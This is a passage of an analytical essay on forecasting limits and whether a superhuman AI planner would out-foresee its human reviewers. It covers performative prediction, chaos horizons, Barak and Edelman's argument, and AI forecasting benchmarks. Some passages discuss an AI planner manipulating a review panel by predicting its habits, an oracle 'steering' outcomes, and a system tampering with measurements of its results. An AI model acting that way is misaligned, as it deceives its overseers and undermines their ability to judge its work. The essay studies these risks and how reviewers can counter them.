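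### Retraining until the forecast is stable

AI developers face the same problem when people act on a model's predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as risky. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The paper calls predictions *performative* when they change the outcomes they predict.

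Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if no other settings would give a lower average error on the data that result when people act on the model's predictions. Retraining the model on those data would therefore leave it unchanged. In the turnout example, the forecast of 0.6 is stable.

The usual way to look for a stable model is to release one, collect new data, retrain it and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this works if

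ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. γ is the least curvature of the developers' error score as the model's settings change, and β limits how much a change in the data can alter that score's slope. If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

For squared error in the turnout example, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so each correction halves the forecast's distance from 0.6. A forecaster who starts at 0.9 and then always publishes the previous turnout would next announce 0.45, 0.675 and 0.5625, and would be within one percentage point of 0.6 after five corrections.

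If people react more strongly, retraining can fail even though a correct forecast exists. Suppose turnout is 1 − forecast. A forecast of 0.5 would come true, but a forecaster who starts at 0.9 gets a turnout of 0.1, then publishes 0.1 and gets 0.9, and keeps alternating between the two. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem shows only that a correct forecast exists, not that repeated corrections will reach it.

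*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method that slows retraining to prevent large jumps, which can help. In this example, a forecaster who moved only halfway from 0.9 towards 0.1 would reach 0.5 in one step. But smaller steps cannot find a stable forecast where none exists. In a case from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

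These results are of limited help to someone writing a ten-year plan. The basic theory assumes that releasing the same model always produces the same reaction, but farmers who have seen several forecasts fail may start to ignore them. An authority that publishes one forecast a year also gets only ten attempts in the decade. A planner that could work out the reaction in advance from other evidence would need fewer attempts, which is one way greater ability could lengthen foresight.

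A stable forecast can still be a poor one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, describe a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error, when each model is scored on the data it would produce. The forecaster does not notice, because data gathered under the current model cannot show how people would have behaved under another.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a forecaster can become more accurate by *learning*, which means fitting the world as it is, or by *steering*, which means moving the world to a state that is easier to predict. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider the same possibility for an "oracle" AI, which is scored on the accuracy of its predictions and can influence the world through them.

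A planner's track record is harder to interpret when its forecasts steer the outcomes. Suppose the river planner forecasts that farms in one valley will give up cotton, banks read the forecast and stop lending to cotton growers, and the farms give up cotton. A panel that only compares forecasts with outcomes would count this as a success and trust the planner more. To tell whether the planner had learned to predict the farms' choices or had steered them, the panel would have to know what would have happened without the forecast, which it cannot observe.

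### Opponents who predict each other

In the examples so far, people react to forecasts without trying to defeat the forecaster. Opponents do try, and the simplest model of this is the game of matching pennies. Two players secretly choose heads or tails, then reveal their choices at the same time. One wins a coin if the choices match, and the other wins a coin if they differ.

Suppose the player who wants a match chooses heads with probability h, where h is at least one half, and the opponent knows this. The opponent's best reply is always to choose tails, which wins a coin with probability h and loses one with probability 1 − h. The average gain is

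h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1

coins per round. If h is 0.6, the opponent gains 20 coins in a hundred rounds on average. If h is 0.5, the opponent gains nothing on average, whatever strategy they use. When both players choose at random with equal odds, neither can do better by changing strategy. A child who decides each move by tossing a fair coin can therefore hold a superhuman opponent to a draw on average.

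A player who chooses heads half the time can still be predictable. Someone who switches after 60 per cent of rounds chooses heads and tails equally often in the long run, but an opponent who notices the habit can win 60 per cent of the rounds. Subtler habits take longer records and better models to detect. A superhuman opponent would therefore have an advantage over someone who randomises badly in their head, but would lose it if that person used a coin.

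The same reasoning applies to enforcing a river plan. Suppose an inspector can visit only one of two valleys each night to look for illegal pumping. If the inspector tosses a coin to choose the valley, a farm that pumps on a given night has a 50 per cent chance of a visit, even if its owner uses an AI system to study every past inspection. An inspector who relies on habit may catch far fewer illegal pumpers, because owners can learn to predict the visits.

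Randomising creates a shared limit, since nobody can predict a fair coin toss well enough to exploit it. But someone has to create this limit deliberately, and it covers only the choices they randomise. It disappears if the opponent can learn the result before moving, for example by predicting the output of a badly designed random number generator.

### Who knows the forecast

Chaos limits a forecast in the same way whoever holds it, but a reflexive limit depends on who knows the forecast and what they can do about it. A planner can avoid the problem that troubled Morgenstern by predicting how a water market will react to each possible announcement and keeping those predictions private, because traders cannot react to a forecast they haven't seen.

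The planner may also predict the reviewer's reactions. A planner with records of many earlier panels might have learnt that members accept high costs that fall after the next election, or that they usually choose the middle of three options. It could then place the plan it was trained to favour between two unattractive ones. Grunberg and Modigliani were writing about prices, so applying their distinction between private and public forecasts to the review of plans is an inference. It requires only that a panel's decisions are somewhat predictable and that the planner has the data to predict them.

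This gives the planner an advantage that neither side has in weather forecasting, because a storm does not respond to either of them. In review, the planner may foresee what the panel will do while the panel cannot foresee what the planner will propose. So the argument's second premise, that the limit applies to both planner and reviewer, does not extend from chaos to reflexivity in general.

The panel can partly correct this imbalance. It can choose at random which parts of a plan to examine in depth, so that even a planner that knows the panel members' habits cannot tell where a weakness would escape notice. It can also make the planner easier to predict by giving it the same problem many times with small changes and comparing the proposals, whereas the planner cannot rerun the panel. With either method, the panel must still be able to recognise a weakness when it sees one.

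### How much of social life can anyone predict?

The theory shows which limits are possible but not how predictable people are in practice. Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to measure this in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), using Twitter because it gave them far more data than researchers can usually get about social behaviour. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to any of 100 popular English-language websites, and tried to predict how often people would retweet each tweet.

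Martin and colleagues used only information available before a tweet appeared to predict its success. They trained their models on the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last. They point out that predictions are generally much better when they include data from the first stage of a tweet's spread, but such predictions cannot show anyone how to write a successful tweet.

They measured the models' accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always guesses the average scores 0. Models that used only the content of the link, including how well it had done before, scored well below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised the score to nearly 0.2. Adding the user's past success raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the 183 million tweets with complete information. Past success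 alone did almost as well as all the information combined, which led the researchers to suspect that much of the remaining variation was chance.

To test this, they simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million accounts, with a fixed chance that each person would pass a post on to each follower. The forecaster in the simulation knew exactly who had started each post and how infectious it was. The best possible R² was 0.93 when all posts were equally infectious, and 0.60 when infectiousness varied by 15 per cent between posts. R² probably fell because the most infectious posts vary most in how far they spread.

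Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge also made predictions much less accurate. In one set of simulations with equally infectious posts, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in estimating infectiousness rose from 20 to 30 per cent. Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit on predictive accuracy is probably close to what their models achieved on real data, and lower still in social systems with less data.

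This is evidence about the role of chance in how people influence one another, not about reflexivity in the sense used here, because Twitter users weren't reacting to the researchers' forecasts. It would support a shared limit on prediction in social systems only if no forecaster could predict the remaining variation.

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that nobody can establish this. They divide prediction error into a truly random part and parts that further work could reduce, which come from poorly measured inputs, poorly measured outcomes and an imperfect model. As with chaos, only the random part limits every predictor. But researchers observe only the total error. When they call some of it "irreducible", they mean that they could not reduce it with the information they had.

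The objection applies to Martin and colleagues' simulation as well as to their data. Their ideal forecaster knew how infectious each post was but not which followers were awake, bored or already interested in the subject. The simulation treats these differences as chance. A forecaster who knew more about the followers might predict the spread of real posts better than the simulated limit suggests. The R² of 0.48, achieved in 2016 with a fairly simple method, is therefore a minimum for how predictable the tweets were. The simulated 0.60 is a maximum only for a forecaster who knows just what the ideal forecaster knew.

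Yan and Rahal's argument does not show that a superhuman planner could predict much more. Some of the missing information may be impossible to collect, and they accept that the random part may be large. They also expect its size to depend on the question. For example, it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and predicting whether someone will have a child is a different problem from predicting when.

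Weather forecasters have equations that let them estimate how far ahead they can predict, but nobody has comparable equations for a river basin's farmers and voters. If the planner claims to know how farmers will respond to a water price eight years from now, the panel cannot reject the claim by pointing to a known limit, as it could with a forecast of the weather on a particular day that year.

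## How much of the planner's advantage survives a common horizon?

The argument's third premise is that past the cap on prediction, the planner's extra intelligence gives it little additional foresight. The amount it gains depends on how fast errors grow and how long the plan is.

### A model with two horizons

Suppose errors in forecasts of a river's flow double every two days. The panel's hydrologists measure the present state of the basin with one sixteenth of the error they can tolerate in a forecast. The error reaches the tolerable level after four doublings, so the panel can forecast the flow 8 days ahead. The planner estimates the same state 16 times more accurately, perhaps by extracting more information from the same gauges. Its error takes eight doublings to reach that level, so it can forecast 16 days ahead.

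The horizon formula gives the planner's lead as

lead = T × log₂(k)

where T is the doubling time and k is the panel's initial error divided by the planner's. With T = 2 and k = 16, the lead is 8 days. The tolerable error drops out, because a panel that demanded more exact forecasts would shorten both horizons by the same amount.

On the day of the vote, only the planner can foresee what happens between day 8 and day 16. That period covers the last 2 days of a 10-day plan, or 20 per cent, and half of a 16-day plan. In a 365-day plan it covers about 2 per cent, and neither the planner nor the panel can foresee the last 349 days.

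If errors double every 60 days instead, the panel can predict 240 days ahead and the planner 480. The planner is still only 16 times more accurate, but its lead is now 240 days.

| Length of plan | Only the planner can foresee, if errors double every 2 days | Only the planner can foresee, if errors double every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2 days (20%) | nothing |
| 16 days | 8 days (50%) | nothing |
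| 365 days | 8 days (2%) | 125 days (34%) |
| 10 years | 8 days (0.2%) | 240 days (7%) |

The third premise therefore holds for a one-year plan in the faster system but fails in the slower one. For a one-year plan, the gap between the planner and the panel is widest when errors double about every 46 days, because the planner can then foresee the whole year and the panel only half of it. The gap shrinks in slower systems and closes once the doubling time reaches about 91 days, when both can foresee the whole year. For a ten-year plan, the gap is widest at a doubling time of about 15 months.

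Real systems differ far more than these examples. AI Impacts compares them by their *Lyapunov time*, the time in which an error grows about 2.7-fold. This is typically less than a second for chaotic activity in neurons, so sixteen times the accuracy would add less than three seconds of foresight. It is probably at least 100,000 years for the slow movement of rock in the earth's mantle, so chaos there puts no practical limit on human plans. Earthquakes are still hard to predict because rock breaks much faster than the mantle moves and because what happens inside a fault is hard to measure.

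In the model, better measurement always lengthens the horizon, but a strict limit of the kind Lorenz proposed would reduce the planner's lead. If small-scale motion made every forecast useless after 12 days, the planner would be only 4 days ahead of the panel. If the limit were 8 days, the planner would have no lead.

### Forecasts made after the vote

The 2 per cent figure describes what the planner can foresee on the day the panel votes. A fixed plan can't use any more foresight than that, but an authority that measures the river every day can. On 1 March the planner can foresee the flow up to 17 March, and the panel's hydrologists up to 9 March. Both horizons then move forward by a day each day for ten years. The planner never foresees more than 16 days ahead, but it can make every release with 8 more days of foresight than the hydrologists would have.

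The value of those 8 days depends on how long the operators need to act. If they need 12 days to lower a reservoir enough to absorb a large flood, the planner can warn them in time and the hydrologists cannot. If the operators need only 5 days, either warning is early enough.

Nobody has made these forecasts yet when the panel votes, so the panel has to decide whether to let the planner make and act on them, rather than assess the forecasts themselves. The part of the plan that only the planner can foresee on voting day may therefore be tiny, even though the planner would go on to manage the basin much better than people could.

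### The AI adviser and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay makes the fullest case for the third premise. They accept that AI systems will surpass people in fields such as software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubt that this superiority extends to long-term strategy. They argue that we should compare AI systems with long-term goals to people who have short-term AI tools, because people will not face such systems unaided.

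Their central claim is that information processing brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens, which they illustrate with a graph they call a cartoon. At first, the better forecaster's advantage grows, because predicting further ahead takes more skill and data. Past some horizon, even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than simple rules of thumb, which anyone of moderate ability can apply. They compare this with the advice of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to work on questions where effort improves the forecast and skip both those that a rule of thumb can answer and those on which even statistical models do no better than chance.

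The model with two horizons behaves in much the same way, because the planner's lead covers the largest share of a plan when the plan ends at the planner's horizon. But this simplified picture does not specify a timescale. Skill might stop helping after two weeks or after two years, and the essay's examples, weather and the economy as a whole, do not establish when it stops helping in other systems.

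Barak and Edelman imagine two ways of running a company. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and suggests some of its own, but people choose. The adviser has to explain each suggestion by its effect on something they can measure, for example that selling a product at a loss will increase market share. In the second, an AI chief executive chooses a whole long-term strategy. The individual steps need not improve any measure, and the strategy works only if the company keeps following it. Nobody can briefly explain why the strategy is good, so the board would have to follow it blindly.

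Barak and Edelman compare such an elaborate strategy to a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because there is a good answer to every reply. If the opponent has 30 legal moves each turn, an explanation covering five of the opponent's turns has to follow 30⁵, or about 24 million, lines of play, which is more than a board of directors could check. They argue that a board will rarely need to, because the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to be much use. This is close to the fourth premise, that good plans for unpredictable systems cannot depend on long chains of foreseen consequences.

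They also consider an AI chief executive with superhuman intuition that makes successful decisions it cannot explain. They cannot rule this out, but found no support for it in the successes of deep learning up to 2022. They add that the gut feelings of great chief executives are often more about which measures matter most, such as market share or short-term profit, than about particular decisions.

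One commenter doubted that the adviser leaves people in charge. A chief executive can read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, while by the commenter's rough estimate an AI system could take in about 30 million times as much of a large company's data. An AI chief executive has an advantage if a central decision-maker benefits from that information. If AI tools first condense it for a human chief executive, the tools make many of the important choices before the human sees anything. Barak and Edelman could still be right that nobody can foresee the company's position in ten years. But their adviser keeps people in control only if they can judge its advice, which is the difficulty the river panel started with.

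The essay also gives reasons to expect developers to train AI systems mostly on short tasks. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, and Barak and Edelman argue that the useful signal may shrink exponentially as the task gets longer. If every step carries a 1 per cent chance of a dead end, about 37 per cent of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. Nobody can rerun a decade in a river basin the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else. Training on short tasks should then do little to encourage long-term goals, although one commenter replied that systems trained this way might learn to tamper with the measurements of their short-term results.

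This part of the essay has held up less well than the part about chaos. As the essay says, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and similar settings in 2022, but developers have since used it for a much wider range of work. Commenters also pointed out that language models learn a good deal about the long-run behaviour of the world, even though their basic training consists only of predicting the next word.

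### What the Swedish scores can show

For evidence about human planners, Barak and Edelman use figures that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. The examinations scored each man's cognitive ability, and the researchers could compare that score with his later occupation.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
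|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

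Barak and Edelman count mayors, members of parliament and chief executives as having the longest horizons, in time or in the number of people involved. These leaders earn more than the professionals in the table but mostly score lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean. They find it implausible, though possible, that companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, given how much companies pay them.

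The scores show that a man could run a large Swedish company without an exceptional test result, but this doesn't mean that intelligence stops helping. AI Impacts points out that the same pattern would appear if companies had to trade off intelligence against other useful qualities, such as charisma.

A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a chief executive's performance depends equally on ten unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence, and companies hire from the best 1 per cent of candidates. Their hires will average only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the Swedish figure for large companies. Yet in this example, an extra point of intelligence improves performance just as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The average is low because people who are outstanding in one trait are usually ordinary in most of the others.

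The comparison between occupations has other weaknesses. Medical schools choose applicants largely by their academic results, and voters do not choose mayors that way, so the scores partly reflect how people enter each job. Among the chief executives, scores rise with company size. If a larger company means a longer horizon, as the essay's definition suggests, this trend is evidence against its claim.

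We could learn little about a planner far outside the human range even from perfect data on Swedish men. The average scores in the table differ by less than one standard deviation, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if someone could read every document in the company or test a decision in a million simulations.

AI Impacts agrees that the essay has found something important, but would change two parts of the claim. The relevant "time horizon" should depend on how chaotic or complex the system is, because a year is a long time in some systems and a short time in others. In a chaotic system, each further gain in intelligence brings less benefit, but doing as well as possible may still take just as much skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and use. AI Impacts concludes that the gap in skill is probably smaller than we might expect, but that the essay does not show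 it to be close to zero. People are also bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable.

### Noise, growth and undiscovered regularities

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected that the essay misapplies chaos theory. Many chaotic systems stay within fixed bounds, and knowing how they started eventually becomes useless for predicting their state. A reservoir's level behaves roughly this way. It stays between empty and full, and knowing today's level is almost no help in predicting the level in fifty years. Kosoy argued that wealth and technology behave differently. They have physical limits, but humanity is nowhere near them, and economic growth has continued for a long time without settling into random variation around a fixed level. She concluded that an AI system could still have a large advantage in long-term planning.

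Barak answered that we can split such a process into a trend, which a fairly simple rule predicts about as well as anything can, and a chaotic part, which is only noise in the long run. Complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so he expects simple rules to account for most of the achievable accuracy.

To illustrate his point about complexity, suppose a decision depends on 21 yes-or-no facts, each as likely to be true as false, and the planner has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about each. If the right decision depends on whether most of the facts are true, the planner gets it right about 86 per cent of the time. If it depends on whether the number of true facts is odd or even, a single mistake reverses the answer, and the planner is right only about 55 per cent of the time. A strategy that needs every detail to be correct resembles the odd-or-even rule.

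Barak's answer is a good reason to distrust intricate long-range plans, and it supports the fourth premise. It supports the third less, because a simple rule can be hard to discover. Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion are simple enough for a schoolchild to learn, but astronomers had watched the planets for thousands of years before he found them.

Kosoy replied that many processes run at once on very different timescales, and that slow processes respond to the typical state of fast ones. A planner could therefore start with the slowest process it cares about and work back to what the faster ones must do. In the river basin, it might first decide how much groundwater the region should have in thirty years, then how much farms may pump each year. It could leave each weekly release until that week, so the long-term plan wouldn't require forecasts of individual storms.

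*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* allows for more discoveries of this kind. Most people expect human science to keep making progress, so anyone who claims that people have already found nearly all the regularities must explain why a superhuman planner would find little. The essay does not identify what remains to be found or measure the planner's advantage, so it shows only that the third premise needs evidence.

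In the model with two horizons, a new regularity can matter much more than better instruments. Making the planner 16 times more accurate adds only 8 days to its horizon when errors double every two days. Suppose instead that the planner discovers that crop losses depend mainly on a slowly changing quantity, whose errors double every 60 days. A forecaster who could see 8 days ahead can now see 240 days ahead with no gain in accuracy. The panel can also use the discovery once the planner has explained it and the hydrologists have tested it against old records.

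### Small advantages that add up

A planner can also do well in the long run without predicting far ahead. Suppose it bets one coin on each of 1,000 rounds of a game that pays even money, and wins each round with probability 0.52. It can predict each round only slightly better than chance. On average it wins 520 rounds and loses 480, which leaves it 40 coins ahead. The standard deviation is about 32 coins, so it finishes ahead with probability about 0.89.

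The average gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the typical deviation grows only with the square root of that number. The planner has about a 0.62 probability of being ahead after 100 rounds and is almost certain to be ahead after 10,000. So even if the third premise were true of every round, meaning that neither the planner nor anyone else foresees the later ones, the planner would still almost always win a long game.

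Small advantages add up only if the rounds are largely independent and the gains last. Kosoy's distinction between bounded and unbounded quantities helps show which gains last. If better releases save some water each week, the saving lasts only until the reservoir next fills, when any surplus goes over the spillway. The authority keeps any money it saves on repairs, and can spend it on better pumps, which save more. We should therefore expect small advantages to add up more in finance, research and building infrastructure than in tasks that start afresh every season.

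Barak and Edelman could reply that people with short-term AI tools would collect the same small gains, which seems right for competition between companies. The river panel, however, has to find out whether the planner has an advantage at all. If the planner's true success rate is 52 per cent, its expected record takes about 2,500 rounds to reach two standard deviations above what a coin would produce. At one decision a day, that is nearly seven years. The panel might therefore not detect an advantage large enough to decide the outcome of a ten-year plan until most of the plan is over.

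### Changing a system instead of forecasting it

A planner that cannot forecast a system may be able to make it more predictable. The river authority could line a winding channel with concrete, so that water takes a known time to travel down it, or replace a water market with fixed contracts, so that the authority no longer has to guess the price. AI Impacts expects any intelligent planner to favor such changes, since planning is easier when there is less chaos. It notes that the political scientist James C. Scott made a related observation: planned forests, farms and cities tend to be less complex than unplanned ones.

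Fluids are harder to constrain than solid objects, which engineers can put on a track. AI Impacts says cloud seeding can partly control the weather, but that anyone trying to do so would have to adjust their interventions daily as new uncertainties grew. Such a plan still relies on feedback and needs only short forecasts. Control can also rely on speed. One commenter on the pinball argument cited fusion reactors, where fairly simple but very fast control systems hold a turbulent plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

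Other interventions need no feedback. Vibration can hold a pendulum upright without any measurement of its position, and a concrete channel carries water without anyone monitoring the flow. These fixed plans succeed in systems that were unpredictable before the intervention. Good plans therefore don't always have to rely on feedback and robustness in chaotic or reflexive systems, and the fourth premise applies only where the planner cannot remove the unpredictability or where removing it would take too many resources.

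A plan that makes the river more regular may be easier to review, because an engineer can calculate the flow in a concrete channel. But the panel's gauge records are from the old river, so it has less experience to draw on when checking the planner's claims about the new one. The panel also has to decide whether it wants the change, since a straight channel may destroy wetlands and the easiest way to make farmers predictable is to leave them fewer choices.

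## Do better models help planners more than reviewers?

In the model with two horizons, the planner was 16 times more accurate than the panel at everything it forecast. A real planner's advantage would vary by subject. The counterargument is that better models lengthen foresight most where data are plentiful and outcomes arrive quickly, and that they help the planner more than the reviewer. The panel may also be unable to tell which parts of a plan rest on better foresight and which on guesswork.

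Quick outcomes help forecasters, who can correct their mistakes only after learning what happened. In ten years, a river authority can check about 3,650 forecasts of the next day's flow but only two successive five-year forecasts. It could make many five-year forecasts at once, about crops, prices and groundwater, but one long drought might decide most of them. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that people's overconfidence depends on how often they get feedback and what kind they get, and that weather forecasters seem particularly well *calibrated*. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen.

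A planner might therefore forecast next week's flows far better than any hydrologist, but predict the next government's water policy no better than a local journalist could. The plan would present both forecasts in equally fluent prose.

### How much further skilled forecasters can see

The best evidence that skill lengthens foresight comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of events, such as a naval clash in the South China Sea. Each year the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, called its most accurate 2 per cent *superforecasters*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) describes how the project put these people into elite teams, where they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions. The Hindustan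 Times (2026) reports that superforecasters in the study could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Other accounts of the project give smaller ratios. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a comparison in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. In *How much better can we get*, a set of slides on Nomura's website, Tetlock compares 400 days for superforecaster teams with 150 for ordinary forecasters. All three versions suggest that ordinary forecasters were far from any limit that everyone shares.

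*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis of why training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters made forecasts more accurate. More than half of the gain came from reducing *noise*, the random variation in people's judgements, and the rest came from less bias and better information. An AI system could gain in the same way, by giving similar answers to similar questions, without knowing anything that people don't.

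These results support step (a) of the counterargument, that human foresight often falls well short of the cap, at least for political and economic events up to about a year away. AI Impacts cautions that the comparison may not hold for other kinds of questions, such as those about the weather. Where errors double every day, greater consistency could not extend foresight from 60 days to 300.

### Are the best forecasters already near the limit?

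Even if most people are far from the limit, the best human forecasters might be close to it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that geopolitical events are so random that much of the error in forecasting them is unavoidable, and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at this task, particularly teams with simple automated tools. They admit that the prediction needs care, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human faults such as poor calibration.

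If they are right, the planner's intelligence would add little to the political parts of a river plan, as the third premise implies. But they compare AI with trained forecasters, and a panel of hydrologists and local officials may forecast elections no better than ordinary volunteers. The planner could therefore forecast much better than the panel without beating any superforecaster. Yan and Rahal's objection to claims of "irreducible" error also applies here, so we can only see whether more accurate forecasters keep appearing.

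The main public test is ForecastBench, an ongoing competition between AI systems that also includes scores for superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the organisers announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). When the leading system, made by Cassi AI, was compared with the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

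A high p-value shows only that a test found no clear difference between two forecasters, not that they are equally good. The institute says the results fit parity better than AI superiority. AI systems did best on the data-series questions, where a preliminary ranking put 17 entries above the superforecasters. We would expect this if the counterargument is right, because such questions are easier for a forecaster that can look up large amounts of data and work out how often similar events have happened.

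Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast* (2026). The human scores came from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare those scores with the scores of AI systems that answered different questions up to two years later. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's objection is sound, although the company has a commercial interest in the answer. In the original tournaments, people who worked in teams beat people who worked alone in all four years, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

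### Beating people and beating the market

Another objection is that a system could score well on ForecastBench by copying prediction markets. People in these markets trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a 60 per cent chance. ForecastBench shows its entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

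*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, compared 527 entries with the market using the *Brier score*. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 per cent for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and lower is better. Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. A few of so many entries will look good by luck, so Dominus allowed for the number of tests, and after that none did demonstrably better than the market. The standard was demanding because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was newer than the price in the questions.

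ForecastBench also converts these scores to an index on which always answering 50 per cent scores 50 points. Its own basic versions of AI models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, the superforecasters scored 75.6, and Cassi AI's system scored 76.6. So the basic models had almost no information about these events beyond the market price, while the best system and the superforecasters both seem to have added some.

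Dominus gives p-values of 0.004 for Cassi AI's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters when each is tested alone, and considers testing them alone fair because other people had already singled them out. This is too generous to Cassi AI, because the institute had singled out Cassi AI's system for ranking highly in the same competition, partly on the same questions, so Dominus's test was not independent of that ranking. The superforecasters' figure does not have this problem, but it rests on only 57 market questions.

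If the best AI systems forecast barely better than market prices, a panel can do nearly as well by reading the price. But this works only for questions that many people trade on, which rules out questions like the level of a particular reservoir in year eight of a plan.

### The Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, AI systems won first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants on a forecasting website. The questions included the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. No AI system had won before. In the previous cup, people took the top two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026).

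Luck can strongly affect the results of a contest with about 50 questions, and the Hindustan Times notes that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring also rewards entrants for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favours a system that can check the news at any hour over a person who has to fit forecasting around a job. In July, Good Judgment cited reports from Metaculus that its professional forecasters had led AI systems by a large margin in every quarterly comparison.

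By autumn 2026, AI systems were competitive with very good human forecasters, but nobody had shown that they were clearly better than the best human teams. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their prediction about forecasting among those that events had already falsified or soon would. It may soon be falsified, but the evidence does not yet settle the question. AI systems may have reached the same ceiling as superforecasters, or they may be passing the human level on their way up. If their forecasting scores stop improving near the superforecasters' level while models keep getting better at other tasks, a shared ceiling will look more likely.

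The record also provides little evidence about long plans. The cup covers four months, and one forecaster at an AI forecasting company told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an edge over several years, though good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this. Developers can speed up a system's learning by giving it only old data and asking it about events that have since happened, then changing its instructions and trying again. This allows far more practice than a person could get. But there are few separate decades to practise on, and a model's training data may already include how they turned out.

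### Thirty ventures and 346 managers

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared AI systems with people who evaluate business plans, asking which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps pay for new products. The projects launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers publicly archived every prediction before the results were known, so no model could have memorised the answers.

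The models, managers and investors all worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The researchers divided the same comparisons among 346 managers and combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all the projects on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology.

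| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the results | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 19% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was exactly right, and 0 means it was unrelated to the results. The last column shows how much money a forecaster's five favourites raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

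The best model clearly ranked the projects better than the managers did (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and the paper gives that investor's accuracy on pairs as about 60 per cent in some places and 67 per cent in others. But the last column shows that the managers found the big winners about as well as the leading models did. One project raised $482,000, roughly 40 per cent of the top five's total, so this measure depends heavily on whether a forecaster noticed that one.

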